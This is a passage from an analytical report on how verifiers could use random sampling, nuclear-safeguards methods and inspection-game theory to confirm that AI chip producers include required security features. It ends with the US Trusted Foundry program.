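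If inspectors imaged only one in ten of the 5,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of imaging at least one of the 10,000 bad chips. So they would be less likely to find a change that only imaging can reveal than one that an electrical test can detect.

### Tests that miss bad chips or flag good ones

Real tests miss some bad chips. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a chip that lacks the working feature. A sampled chip reveals a problem only if it is bad and the test flags it, so the verifier replaces p, the share of bad chips, with p times the sensitivity. If 1% of chips are bad and the sensitivity is 70%, the effective share is 0.7%, and the sample grows from 299 to 427 chips. In the 5-million-chip case, it grows from 1,497 to 2,139, which raises the cost of the sampled chips to about $64 million.

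This correction assumes that the test misses altered chips at random, for example because some images are noisy. But if a producer swaps in a cell that looks the same in the images, the test will miss it on every chip, and testing 2,139 chips will be no better than testing one. If there is a 30% chance that the producer has found such a swap, the detection probability can't exceed 70% however many chips the verifier tests. Adding a different kind of test would then help more than testing more chips.

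Tests also sometimes flag good chips. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per chip, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,497 tests is 1 − 0.999^1497, or about 78%, so an honest producer would fail about 78% of inspections under a rule that allows no failures. Reducing that to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 29,000 per chip, and few of the methods described so far have been tested on enough chips to show a rate that low.

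It is more practical to treat an alarm as a reason to look again. Nuclear inspectors compare each item's measured value with its reported value and investigate if the difference exceeds a threshold, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests*. For chips, the second test should work on a different principle, since repeating the first could repeat its mistake. The second test will also wrongly clear some bad chips. If the first test flags 70% of bad chips and the second confirms 90% of those, the combined sensitivity is 63%, and the required sample grows again, to 2,377.

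Some confirmed failures will be accidents. If stray particles ruin the feature in one of every 10,000 chips, a sample of 1,497 will include at least one such chip about 14% of the time. The rule must therefore specify in advance what happens after a confirmed failure. For example, the verifier might look for a physical cause and draw a second sample before accusing anyone.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

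The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, uses nearly the same arithmetic, set out in its glossary of safeguards terms (IAEA, 2022). Inspectors start from a goal amount, usually one "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in processing.

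Inspectors then divide the goal amount by the average amount in each item and round up. This gives D, the smallest number of items that a thief would have to empty. The sample size is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here β is the accepted chance of missing every defective item, so 95% detection means β = 0.05. For 10,000 bad chips in 5 million, the formula gives a sample of 1,498, one more than the exact answer. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the formula never overstates the required sample by more than three items in any case relevant to safeguards.

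The IAEA commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection. In the chip example, these levels would require sampling about 110, 350 and 1,150 chips. Even with a 50% chance of detection, a producer who cheats on this scale in four successive runs would escape all four inspections only 6% of the time. However, the verifier might find out too late to stop the first chips from reaching customers.

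The formula also assumes that every item contains the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when items differ and an operator empties as few of them as possible. Chips differ too, and if a run included some with four times the computing power of the rest, a producer could reach the same total with 2,500 of those. The sample would then have to grow to about 6,000. Sampling each model separately avoids much of this problem.

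### Three sizes of defect

Nuclear inspectors distinguish defects by how much material is missing from an item. All or most of it is gone in a gross defect, some fraction in a partial defect, and only a small fraction in a bias defect. A thief who takes less from each item has to tamper with more items. Suppose a store holds 500 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, and the thief wants 8 kilograms. For a 90% detection probability, the IAEA formula gives these samples:

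| Defect | Taken from each container | Containers affected | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | All 2 kg | 4 | 219 |
| Partial | Half | 8 | 126 |
| Bias | 1% (20 grams) | 400 | 3 |

Inspectors therefore need many quick measurements to find an empty container, but only a few very accurate ones to find small thefts from many containers. The IAEA calls this kind of sampling plan "nested", and the plan uses as few of the most accurate measurements as possible.

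Inspectors use different methods for each size of defect. For gross defects in spent fuel, they can use viewers that show the faint blue glow of fuel rods under water. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) reports that the IAEA has approved two of these viewers for checking that spent fuel is present. For partial defects, inspectors can count neutrons or measure gamma rays, with an uncertainty of 1% to 10%. For bias defects, they send samples to a laboratory for chemical and physical analysis, which typically reduces the uncertainty to 0.1% to 1%, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

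*The effectiveness of sampling plans* notes that a statistic computed over the whole sample detects bias defects better than judging each item separately. Similarly, comparing batch averages helps when checking the power draw of chips.

The IAEA's documents do not discuss chips. The mapping below is a proposal made here, not established practice:

| Defect | Counterpart in a chip | Suitable tests |
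|---|---|---|
| Gross | The feature is missing | Refusal trials, or pictures of the place where the circuit should be |
| Partial | The feature is there, but a setting disables it or some of its blocks are dead | Refusal trials on separate blocks, with the customer's settings |
| Bias | Someone has subtly altered the feature, for example by weakening its random numbers | Detailed imaging, or collecting random numbers and looking for repeats |

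The nuclear plan does not fully suit chips, because a small alteration to a chip may bring the full benefit of cheating. A thief who takes 1% of the plutonium from a container gets 1% of the benefit and has to repeat the theft hundreds of times. A producer who weakens a chip's random number generator may make the whole chip usable without a license, so it would not need to alter more chips than if it had left the feature out. A verifier who copied the nuclear plan and used its most accurate test on only three chips would probably miss the change if only 0.2% of the run had it.

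A few detailed inspections can still be enough because many subtle changes to a chip's circuitry require a change to a mask, which prints that change on every die. This reason has no nuclear equivalent.

### What varies together

If a producer prints the whole run with one altered mask set, every chip has the change and one good inspection will show it. Inspectors would want a few more dies to tell imaging errors from real changes, but not 1,497. If a run uses several mask sets, one die from each may be enough. If the producer writes a setting into each chip separately, inspecting one chip reveals nothing about the others. The verifier then needs the large sample, and so needs a cheap test that leaves the chips fit for sale.

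| Where the producer makes the change | Which chips share it | What the verifier should sample |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Every chip of that version | The files, and a few dies |
| Masks | Every die printed with them | At least one die per mask set |
| Wafer processing | A wafer, or a lot of wafers processed together | Chips from as many lots as possible |
| Packaging | Packages assembled from the same stock of dies | Packages, with every compute die examined |
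| Fuses and keys | Possibly a single chip | A large random sample, with a cheap test |
| Firmware | Every chip running that version, until the next update | Each version, and the version on every chip |

The verifier can save a lot of money by destroying and imaging a small sample and running refusal trials on a larger one. At the prices assumed above, destroying 50 chips and imaging one layer of each would cost about $10.5 million, compared with about $314 million for 1,497 chips. At an assumed five minutes per chip, one test bench could run refusal trials on 1,497 chips in 125 hours. Ten benches could test 15,000 chips in a little over five days, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip if only 1,000 of the 5 million in the run were bad.

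This plan depends on knowing which mask set printed each die. A producer could declare one mask set, use another for 0.2% of the wafers, and leave it off the records. Fifty randomly chosen dies would have only a 10% chance of including one from the undeclared set. Without inspectors at the foundry, the verifier would again need about 1,500 dies to catch a change that only imaging can reveal. Power fingerprints or infrared images might narrow the search, but nobody has shown this on AI chips.

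A sample that looks large enough can also miss bad chips if they are concentrated in a few lots. Foundries usually process wafers in lots of 25. If each wafer yields 50 good chips, a run of 5 million consists of 4,000 lots, and 10,000 bad chips could all come from eight of them. An inspector who picks 60 lots at random and tests 25 chips from each has tested 1,500 chips but has only an 11% chance of finding a bad one. Testing one chip from each of 1,497 different lots raises the chance to about 98%. The producer has to do some extra handling, but the verifier tests no more chips.

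### From the sample to the run

The arithmetic says something about the whole run only if four premises hold:

1. The verifier has a complete list of the chips in the run.
2. The verifier chooses the sample at random, after the producer has finished the chips.
3. Nobody replaces the chosen chips before the test.
4. The sensitivity figure is honest.

A chip that is missing from the list can't be sampled, so a producer could make 10,000 unlisted chips without the feature and still pass every test. Counting wafers might not reveal them. At about 60 dies per wafer, the 100,000 wafers in the example carry 6 million dies, of which 5 million work. An error of one percentage point in the reported yield amounts to 60,000 dies, six times the number of unlisted chips.

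Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with "material unaccounted for", the gap between a plant's records and the inspectors' measurements. According to the IAEA glossary, inspectors are unlikely to detect missing material at plants where very large quantities or poor measurements make this gap uncertain. A chip verifier would have to count the rejected dies as well as the good ones, and watch the rejects being destroyed.

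The list also has to cover factories the producer has not declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that early nuclear safeguards focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

The second premise fails if the producer can guess which chips the verifier will test, because it can make sure those chips are good. The producer should therefore hand over a list with each chip's serial number, lot, mask version and settings before the verifier draws random numbers to pick the chips. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear fuel factories, where operators submit operating data to an electronic mailbox in near real time and inspectors arrive at random with little notice.

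The producer must also deliver every chip that the verifier picks. Some will already have shipped or broken, but the verifier should count a missing chip as a failure, or at least investigate it as one. A sample of 1,497 contains only about three bad chips on average, so a producer who could excuse 1% of the sample, or 15 chips, could almost always withhold all the bad ones.

The next risk is that someone substitutes another chip for the one selected. Shavit would have inspectors check that a chip's serial number matches the one they asked for. This works against an owner who has secretly sold the chip, but it is weaker against the producer, who writes the serial numbers and could put the same one on two chips. A physical fingerprint recorded before the sample is drawn would be better evidence. The IAEA lists dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant for the length of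 an inspection among known tricks. It counters borrowing by inspecting several plants at the same time. It also uses seals, and notes that inspectors have to examine the container and how the seal is attached as well as the seal itself.

An accurate sensitivity figure is probably the hardest premise to satisfy, because someone has to measure how often the test catches real alterations. Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 of 24 swapped cells. That result would support a claim of at least 88% sensitivity with 95% confidence if the swaps had been a random selection of what a cheating producer might do, but they were not. A verifier could ask a separate team to prepare altered chips, mix them with good ones, and see how many the inspectors find. The team should include the alterations it thinks are hardest to detect, and the verifier should use the lowest detection rate for any type of alteration,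 not the average.

### Reading the result

If all four premises hold, the test never errs, and all 1,497 chips pass, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10,000 of the 5 million chips violate the rule. This is an upper bound on the defect rate, and ASTM (2023), a standards organization, publishes a standard for calculating it when a sample shows no defects. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) similarly explains in its guidance on inspecting shipments for plant pests that sampling can never prove a pest is absent, only that its frequency is below a stated level, with a stated confidence.

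The 95% is the probability of catching a producer that made 10,000 bad chips, not the probability that the producer is honest. How much a clean result should reassure the verifier depends on what it believed before. Suppose the verifier thinks the producer made either 10,000 bad chips or none. If it first thought these were equally likely, it should now put the chance of cheating at about 5%. If it was already 90% sure that the producer had cheated, it should still put the chance at 31%. A verifier that strongly distrusts the producer therefore needs a larger sample to be equally reassured.

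The sample is much less likely to detect smaller violations. It would detect a violation involving 1,000 bad chips only 26% of the time, and one involving 100 bad chips 3% of the time. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the harm from chips that get through by giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that nobody who arranged for a bad batch could reliably buy all of it. A hundred bad chips scattered among thousands of customers would be of little use to anyone planning a large secret data center.

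A clean result also covers only the modes, programs and firmware that the inspectors tested. A single confirmed failure disproves the claim that every chip complies, but it does little to show how many chips are bad. At 95% confidence, one failure in a sample of 1,497 is consistent with about 85 to 18,600 bad chips in the run. To find out whether the failure was an accident or part of a hidden batch, the verifier would need a follow-up sample concentrated on chips that share a production lot, mask set or packaging line with the bad one.

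Sampling is nearly useless when a single bad chip could do the damage, such as by letting someone extract a powerful model from a controlled system. To have a 95% chance of finding one bad chip among 5 million, the verifier would have to test 4.75 million of them. A rule meant to prevent this kind of damage needs a test cheap enough to run on every chip.

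## Sampling against a producer who chooses how to cheat

The sample sizes worked out so far assume that a fixed number of chips in a run are bad. A producer who cheats chooses that number, as well as what to change, in which batch and when, and can take the verifier's sampling plan into account. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish this problem from quality control, where nobody is trying to outwit the inspector.

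Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides how to use a limited number of inspections. Dresher (1962) analyzed an early one in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. One of his examples was a treaty limiting military production, with inspectors who could examine only a fixed number of items from an assembly line. He allowed for the possibility that someone had tampered with the stock they sampled from.

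### A game with numbers

Suppose that for each production run the verifier either inspects or doesn't, and that an inspection always catches a violation. The first number in each cell is the verifier's payoff and the second is the producer's.

| | Producer complies | Producer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | −1, 0 | −3, −4 |
| Verifier does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

The verifier loses 1 for each inspection and 10 if cheating goes undetected. The producer gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 4 if caught. The verifier still loses 3 when it catches a violation, because it would have preferred compliance.

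No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the verifier always inspects, the producer complies, and the inspections start to look like a waste of money. If the verifier then stops, the producer cheats. A predictable rule such as "inspect every fifth run" also fails, because the producer would cheat in the other four. The verifier has to inspect at random, often enough that the producer gains nothing by cheating. If it inspects with probability p, the producer's average gain from cheating is 1 × (1 − p) − 4 × p, which is zero when p is 20%.

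The producer also has to be unpredictable, or the verifier would know when it could skip inspection. If the producer cheats with probability q, the verifier loses an average of 1 × (1 − q) + 3 × q per run if it inspects and 10 × q if it doesn't. These are equal when q is one in eight, and the average loss is then 1.25 per run. At these odds neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

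The verifier can greatly reduce its loss by announcing in advance how often it will inspect. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, worked out a solution of this kind. If the verifier commits to inspecting 21% of runs, the producer loses 0.05 on average by cheating, so it complies, and the verifier's loss falls from 1.25 per run to 0.21. The producer can't make a similar announcement, because it has already promised to comply and cannot openly say that it will cheat.

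The announcement works only if the producer believes it. Once the producer complies, the verifier is tempted to skip inspections, and the producer knows this. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) therefore has the inspector use a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds the other side can check. For chips, both sides could contribute random numbers to a public draw after the producer hands over its list.

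Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied the model to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In the model, the right share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, and the real figures roughly fitted. The model also predicts that fines should cover the cost of the inspectors, but according to the city treasurer they covered only about half. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers recognizing the inspectors before the check begins, which means the checks are not really random.

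### When cheating does not pay

An inspection of chips does not catch every violation, so let P be the probability that it does. Write g for what the producer gains if nobody notices, and b for what it loses if the verifier catches it. Cheating brings (1 − P) × g − P × b on average. This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when

P > g / (g + b)

Avenhaus derives the same condition for a state deciding whether to break an arms-control treaty. If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating undetected, the verifier needs a detection probability of just over 20%. In the example of 10,000 bad chips in a run of 5 million (0.2%), the verifier reaches that probability by sampling 112 chips, compared with 1,497 for 95%.

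| Loss compared with gain | Detection needed | Chips to test if 0.2% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 19 times the gain | 5% | 26 |
| 4 times the gain | 20% | 112 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 347 |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | 804 |
| One-nineteenth of the gain | 95% | 1,497 |

Testing a sample of 112 chips might deter a producer from cheating, but it would give the verifier very little assurance that the producer has complied. If the verifier puts the probability of cheating at 50% before testing and all 112 chips pass, that probability falls only to about 44%. The small sample makes sense only if the verifier has good reason to think the producer does the same deterrence calculation.

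The producer may also choose a smaller violation. Suppose the loss from being caught is 4 at any scale, for example because the producer loses its license to sell, and the gain is 1 per 10,000 bad chips. A sample of 112 chips then deters a violation of 10,000 chips. But 5,000 bad chips bring a gain of 0.5, and the sample catches them only 10.6% of the time. The producer's expected profit is 0.5 × 0.894 − 4 × 0.106, or about 0.02. Testing 125 chips removes the profit at every scale.

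A fine per chip works much less well. If the fine is always four times the gain from the bad chips, the verifier needs a 20% chance of detecting a violation of any size, which means testing 1,116 chips when 1,000 are bad. A heavy fixed loss requires much less testing, but it is much harsher on a producer whose chips failed by accident.

### Whether the loss is real

The formula assumes that the producer suffers the loss whenever the verifier finds a bad chip. In practice the producer may dispute the finding, or a government may decide that imposing a penalty is not worth a trade quarrel. If only half of detected violations lead to a penalty, and the producer otherwise keeps its gain, the verifier in the 20% example needs a 40% chance of detection, which means testing 256 chips. If fewer than one in five lead to a penalty, even testing every chip would not deter that producer.

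A commercial producer could plausibly face a loss large enough to deter cheating. If customers would pay an extra $30,000 for each chip without the feature, selling 10,000 of them would bring in $300 million more. A loss of four times that would be $1.2 billion, or 0.8% of the $150 billion run. A regulator with power over the company could impose that loss by halting sales for a few days, but a foreign regulator may have no way to do so.

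The producer also has to believe that the verifier would find its change. A producer confident that its alteration is invisible will put P at zero, whatever the true value. The verifier could publish the results of its blind trials with planted chips, but only as totals, because a producer could learn from a list of undetected alterations which ones to use.

The condition is hardest to meet when the producer is a state that expects a secret stock of chips to decide a race for advanced AI. Aarne and Petrie model two powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Each values the agreement at 1 as long as both keep it. Winning an unrestricted race is worth U, a race ends in catastrophe for both with probability c, and the state that cheats first wins with probability w. Losing is worth zero, like catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

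U × (1 − c) × w < 1

With their assumed values of 1.5 for U and 10% for c, a state would cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74%. Quick detection brings w down toward 50%, because the other side starts racing sooner. But even at 50% the condition fails once U exceeds about 2.2, so a state that valued victory that highly would cheat even if it expected the other side to find out at once.

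Aarne and Petrie think U would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra resources in proportion to their amount, and near 1 for a state mostly content with what it has. They use 1.5, a judgment between the two, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. They also acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look somewhat more stable than it would be.

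Against a state of this kind, better sampling only helps if it reveals the violation early enough for others to respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay after which detection still serves the purpose of the agreement. For chips, this might be the time it takes to ship, install and use them, probably months. A verifier that finishes its imaging a year after the chips leave the factory would then be too late.

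### Choosing what to change

A producer who knows the verifier's tests will look for a violation that they miss. Suppose the verifier can afford either 1,497 refusal trials or a certain amount of imaging. Each has a 95% chance of finding the kind of violation it tests for and no chance of finding the other kind. If the verifier always runs refusal trials, the producer will make a change that only imaging can reveal.

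Choosing between the two tests by coin toss would give a 47.5% chance of detecting either kind of cheating. Splitting the budget equally between them would raise this to 78%, because the first few hundred chips tested add more to the detection probability than the last few hundred. The coin toss is useful mainly for tests that can't sensibly be halved, such as sending samples to a synchrotron.

Neither approach helps against a change that no test detects, such as a swap between cells that look the same in images and behave the same in the trials. The producer will prefer that change however the verifier divides its budget. Even a crude test for it would help. If a test detected such a swap on only 30% of altered chips, the verifier would need to run it on 372 chips to reach the 20% threshold.

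A producer may gain more by altering some batches than others. Suppose the verifier can examine one of two batches closely enough to catch any violation in it. Undetected cheating gains the producer 1 in an ordinary batch and 4 in a batch of the fastest chips, and getting caught means a loss of 4 in either case. Deterrence then requires a detection probability of at least 20% for the ordinary batch and 50% for the fast one, so the verifier could deter cheating in both by examining the ordinary batch 30% of the time and the fast batch 70% of the time. If there were three fast batches, one inspection could cover each of them only a third of the time, which is less than the 50% needed. Avenhaus describes the same pattern in arms control. Inspectors have to put more effort where cheating is more profitable, which is also where cheating concentrates.

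### Inspections spread over time

In Dresher's game the inspector has fewer inspections than production periods, and the other side can count them as they happen. Take one inspection, four quarters, and a producer who wants to cheat once, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 4. Von Stengel's formulas give the verifier's best plan:

1. Inspect in the first quarter with a probability of 1/8.
2. If the inspection is still unused, inspect in the second quarter with a probability of 1/7.
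3. If it is still unused, inspect in the third quarter with a probability of 1/6.
4. Otherwise inspect in the last quarter.

Overall, the inspection has a one-in-eight chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a five-in-eight chance of falling in the last. This plan doesn't deter the producer, who can wait for the inspection and then cheat safely if it comes before the last quarter, which happens 37.5% of the time. Von Stengel shows that announcing the odds makes the inspected side comply only while inspections remain.

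The verifier can avoid this by not fixing the number of inspections. If it inspects each quarter with a probability of 25%, it still averages one inspection a year, but the producer can never be sure that a quarter will go uninspected. Cheating then has an average payoff of 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25. The drawback is an uneven workload, with two or more inspections in about one year in four. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency and a public randomization device instead of a fixed number.

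Another way is to hide the inspections. An importing state or a regulator can buy chips through ordinary dealers, so the producer will not know whether this year's inspection has already happened. Avenhaus compares visible and hidden inspections in a model where a thorough check at the end of the year finds every violation, so a producer that cheats gains only from the time before it is caught. With no earlier inspection, the producer is deterred only if its loss from being caught exceeds its gain from a full year of cheating. One visible inspection in the middle of the year lowers that threshold to half a year's gain. By the model's formulas, one hidden inspection on a random date lowers it to about 37% of a year's gain. These figures assume that the extra inspection makes no errors.

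Evidence of cheating lasts longer in chips than in many other things that inspectors check. In Dresher's game, a violation that nobody inspects at the time goes undetected forever. But a verifier can set aside a few random chips from every run and open them years later, so a producer who cheats in a quarter without an inspection can still be caught. This works well for circuitry and fuse settings, but less well for firmware, which the designer can change after the reserve chips have gone into storage.

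The verifier will not usually know how many violations have already succeeded. Von Stengel proved that in his model the best probability of inspecting does not depend on that number, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to its gain. A fixed penalty would deter small violations better, but this result would no longer apply.

### False alarms and disputed chips

False alarms weaken deterrence as well as costing money, because they reduce the reward for honesty. Let α be the probability that an inspection of an honest producer ends in a false alarm, and f the cost of that to the producer. Avenhaus's condition for compliance becomes

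P > (g + α × f) / (g + b)

If the producer gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught, a 10% chance of a false alarm that costs it 2 raises the required detection probability from 20% to 24%, and the sample from 112 chips to 138. A smaller sample also produces fewer false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 good chips, a sample of 112 has about an 11% chance of producing at least one, compared with 78% for a sample of 1,497.

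The verifier can choose how much evidence it requires before raising an alarm. Requiring more means fewer false alarms but more missed violations. Avenhaus found that if the inspector keeps its policy to itself, the other side's best strategy includes some cheating. If the inspector always inspects and credibly announces its alarm threshold, the best response is to comply. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extended the idea to inspections that go on over time.

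Avenhaus's model of inspections over time assumes that the two sides can settle every false alarm beyond doubt. That may not be possible with chips, because a producer can claim that a stray particle ruined the feature. Suppose both sides accept that accidents disable the feature in one chip in 10,000. In a sample of 1,497 chips, the chance of exactly one failure is about 13% for an honest producer and about 14% for one who has added 10,000 deliberately bad chips. One failure is therefore almost no evidence either way, but three failures are more than 400 times as likely with the cheating producer as with the honest one.

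A producer could also hide deliberate failures among the accidental ones that the accepted defect rate allows. At one in 10,000, a run of 5 million chips would contain about 500 accidental failures, and a few hundred deliberate ones would not stand out. A rule could make this harder by requiring features that fail closed, so that a broken feature stops the chip from working. Petrie's security blocks would largely meet this requirement. A stray particle might disable one of a chip's ten thousand blocks, but it's hard to see how it could disable most of them and leave a chip that runs without a license.

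Anti-doping officials deal with disputed results by dividing each athlete's urine between an A bottle and a B bottle, and testing the B bottle if the athlete contests the first result. A chip cannot be divided so easily, but a verifier has several substitutes for a split sample:

- For a test that leaves the chip intact, a second laboratory can repeat it on the same chip. Refusal trials should therefore come before any opening of the package.
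- For imaging, technicians can cut the die in two and give each side a half. If ten thousand blocks are spread over the die, each half contains about 5,000.
- For a change in the masks, the verifier can keep other dies from the same wafer in reserve, though they would prove nothing about a fuse setting.

Retesting helps only if both sides agree that the chip is the one the verifier drew and that nobody has altered it since. A verifier that is a rival state has its own motive to fake a failure, and the producer may accuse it of tampering. Both sides should therefore seal the chip and record its physical fingerprint when the verifier draws it, and a neutral laboratory should settle any dispute. The rules would also need a deadline for the producer to show a physical cause on the die. Otherwise, the producer could delay the penalty by contesting every result.

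### Schemes proposed for AI chips

Aarne and Petrie's scheme for guarantee processors combines several of these ideas. It assigns chips to testing facilities at random, and the protection this gives depends on whether chips are assigned individually or in batches. If the producer has corrupted one of five facilities, individual assignment still sends about 800 of every 1,000 bad chips to honest testers. With batch assignment, a bad batch has a 20% chance of escaping entirely. Individual assignment avoids that risk but requires sorting and tracking each chip.

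A one-in-a-thousand sample has a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 bad devices. That is enough to deter a producer who would lose at least 0.6 times what it stood to gain if caught. Imaging would cover only some of the sampled devices. If one in ten were imaged, the chance of imaging any of the 1,000 bad devices would be 9.5%, and a producer would still gain on average from a change that only imaging reveals unless the loss were more than 9.5 times the gain.

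Another proposal is to give randomly selected devices to security researchers, who would try known and new attacks on them. A producer cannot prepare for an unpublished attack the way it can for an official test procedure. However, researchers choose what to study based on their interests, so nobody can calculate a detection probability from their work. The program is therefore best treated as an addition to the official sample.

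Finally, Aarne and Petrie propose that authorized groups, including intelligence agencies, regularly try to compromise production and receive a reward if they succeed. The results would let the verifier measure P instead of guessing it. Aarne and Petrie see little harm in publishing the procedures, because the most likely attackers are the member states, who would know them anyway.

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, assume a similar opponent, a state with ample resources trying to subvert the agreement. They propose repeated design reviews followed by random checks on chips, but give no sample size for the checks. The deterrence condition would allow a small sample if the penalty were large and certain, but a state that cares enough to attack the scheme is also the least likely to fear the penalty.

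They also recommend whistleblower programs and staff interviews, and expect both to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, including claims about chip production. If testing 112 chips gave a 20% chance of detection and whistleblowers independently gave a 30% chance, the combined chance would be 44%, about the same as testing 290 chips alone. An informant could also reveal a change that no laboratory test would find. But in a state that punishes leaks severely, the chance of detection through whistleblowers might be close to zero.

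### What treaties do

Arms-control treaties use several kinds of inspection. Routine inspections take place at sites a state has declared, on a schedule or at a frequency set by the treaty. A member state can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects another of cheating. Some treaties have allowed inspectors to be stationed permanently at a factory gate. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

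That example comes from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, an analysis that grew out of a two-day event held by Sweden's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. It draws on the centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms. In treaties among many states, 47.4% of the mechanisms use inspectors from an institution, compared with 4.9% in two-state treaties. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, eight to nine times as often.

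Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This would matter a great deal in a dispute over a failed chip. But their figures count provisions in treaty texts, so they show what negotiators have agreed to, not which kind of inspector catches more violations.

They also report that states have historically not invoked challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator. If a producer thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone will demand an inspection, its risk of detection is at most 5% however good the laboratories are, and the deterrence condition requires a penalty at least 19 times the gain. They propose that anomalies in computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. For chip production, the trigger might be a confirmed failure in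 the routine sample, or a gap between the number of wafers processed and the number of chips declared.

Routine random sampling is a better basis for a chip rule than challenge inspections, because it requires no accusation and both sides can know the odds of detection. Challenge inspections would still be needed for factories that a state has not declared, since samples come only from declared production. Monitoring the factory gate would help make the list of chips complete, but ten thousand packaged chips would fit in one truck, and a chip without the feature looks the same from outside as one with it.

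The procedures would also become outdated faster than those of earlier treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection protocols still largely apply because chemical weapons have changed little. AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A new chip generation can bring a new cell library, package and set of test modes, and the verifier would have to remeasure how often its tests catch a planted change before it could announce credible odds of detection.

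## Approving the factory or inspecting the chip: the US defense programs

The tests described so far use product evidence, which comes from the chip or its design files. A buyer can instead rely on process trust, which means approving a factory's owners, staff and procedures, controlling who handles the design and the wafers, and accepting whatever the factory ships.

Process trust covers every chip, including those with changes that no laboratory would find. But the buyer can't tell how likely a change is to be detected, and the trust lasts only as long as the approved people stay in control. With product evidence, a verifier can say how likely a test is to find a given change, and it keeps the results even if it later loses access to the factory. Those results cover only the chips and kinds of change tested.

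The US Department of Defense has bought custom chips from approved factories since 2004, and its research agencies have paid for ways to check chips from factories it doesn't control. The department mainly feared that somebody would add a malicious circuit, not that a producer would leave out a required one, but in both cases the buyer has to find out whether a chip from somebody else's factory matches its design.

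### The Trusted Foundry program

In 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The next year, the department and the National Security Agency (NSA) started the Trusted Foundry Program, built around a contract with IBM. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that IBM was the only US-based company able to supply trusted leading-edge chips. At the time, leading-edge meant features of 90 nanometers or smaller.

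Officials defined trust as confidence that comes from assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a component. The definition does not mention measuring the component. From 2006 the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredited other suppliers, including firms that offered older technologies. Accreditation included security clearances for the site and its staff. A 2012 Pentagon instruction required that custom-made military chips for critical systems come from accredited suppliers.

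By August 2014 the program had 64 suppliers, 16 of which could fabricate chips. Industry officials told GAO that they rarely used any supplier except IBM, mainly because the others lacked the technology they needed. Mak said the department's strategy addressed malicious content and the protection of secrets, but not the risk of depending on a single company. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had complained that the department had "no overall vision" of its future chip needs.

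### When the approved factories changed hands

IBM announced in October 2014 that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners, and the deal closed in July 2015. According to a speaker in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), the sale voided the security clearances of both plants in the program and broke the trusted supply chain.

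The accreditation depended on who controlled the factory, even though the sale did not change the chips. The plants presumably had the same machines and most of the same staff the day after the sale closed.

GAO found no near-term alternative, and the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies reported in a study that the department had no plan for losing its supplier. The department kept its access by negotiating. During the government's review of the foreign purchase, GlobalFoundries promised to continue trusted service for the existing technologies until at least 2018 and agreed to run the former IBM foundry through a US subsidiary.

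A verifier that relied only on factory inspectors could lose its assurance just as suddenly, for example if a government expelled them. It would then know nothing about chips made afterward unless it could test them.

### Why approved factories fell behind

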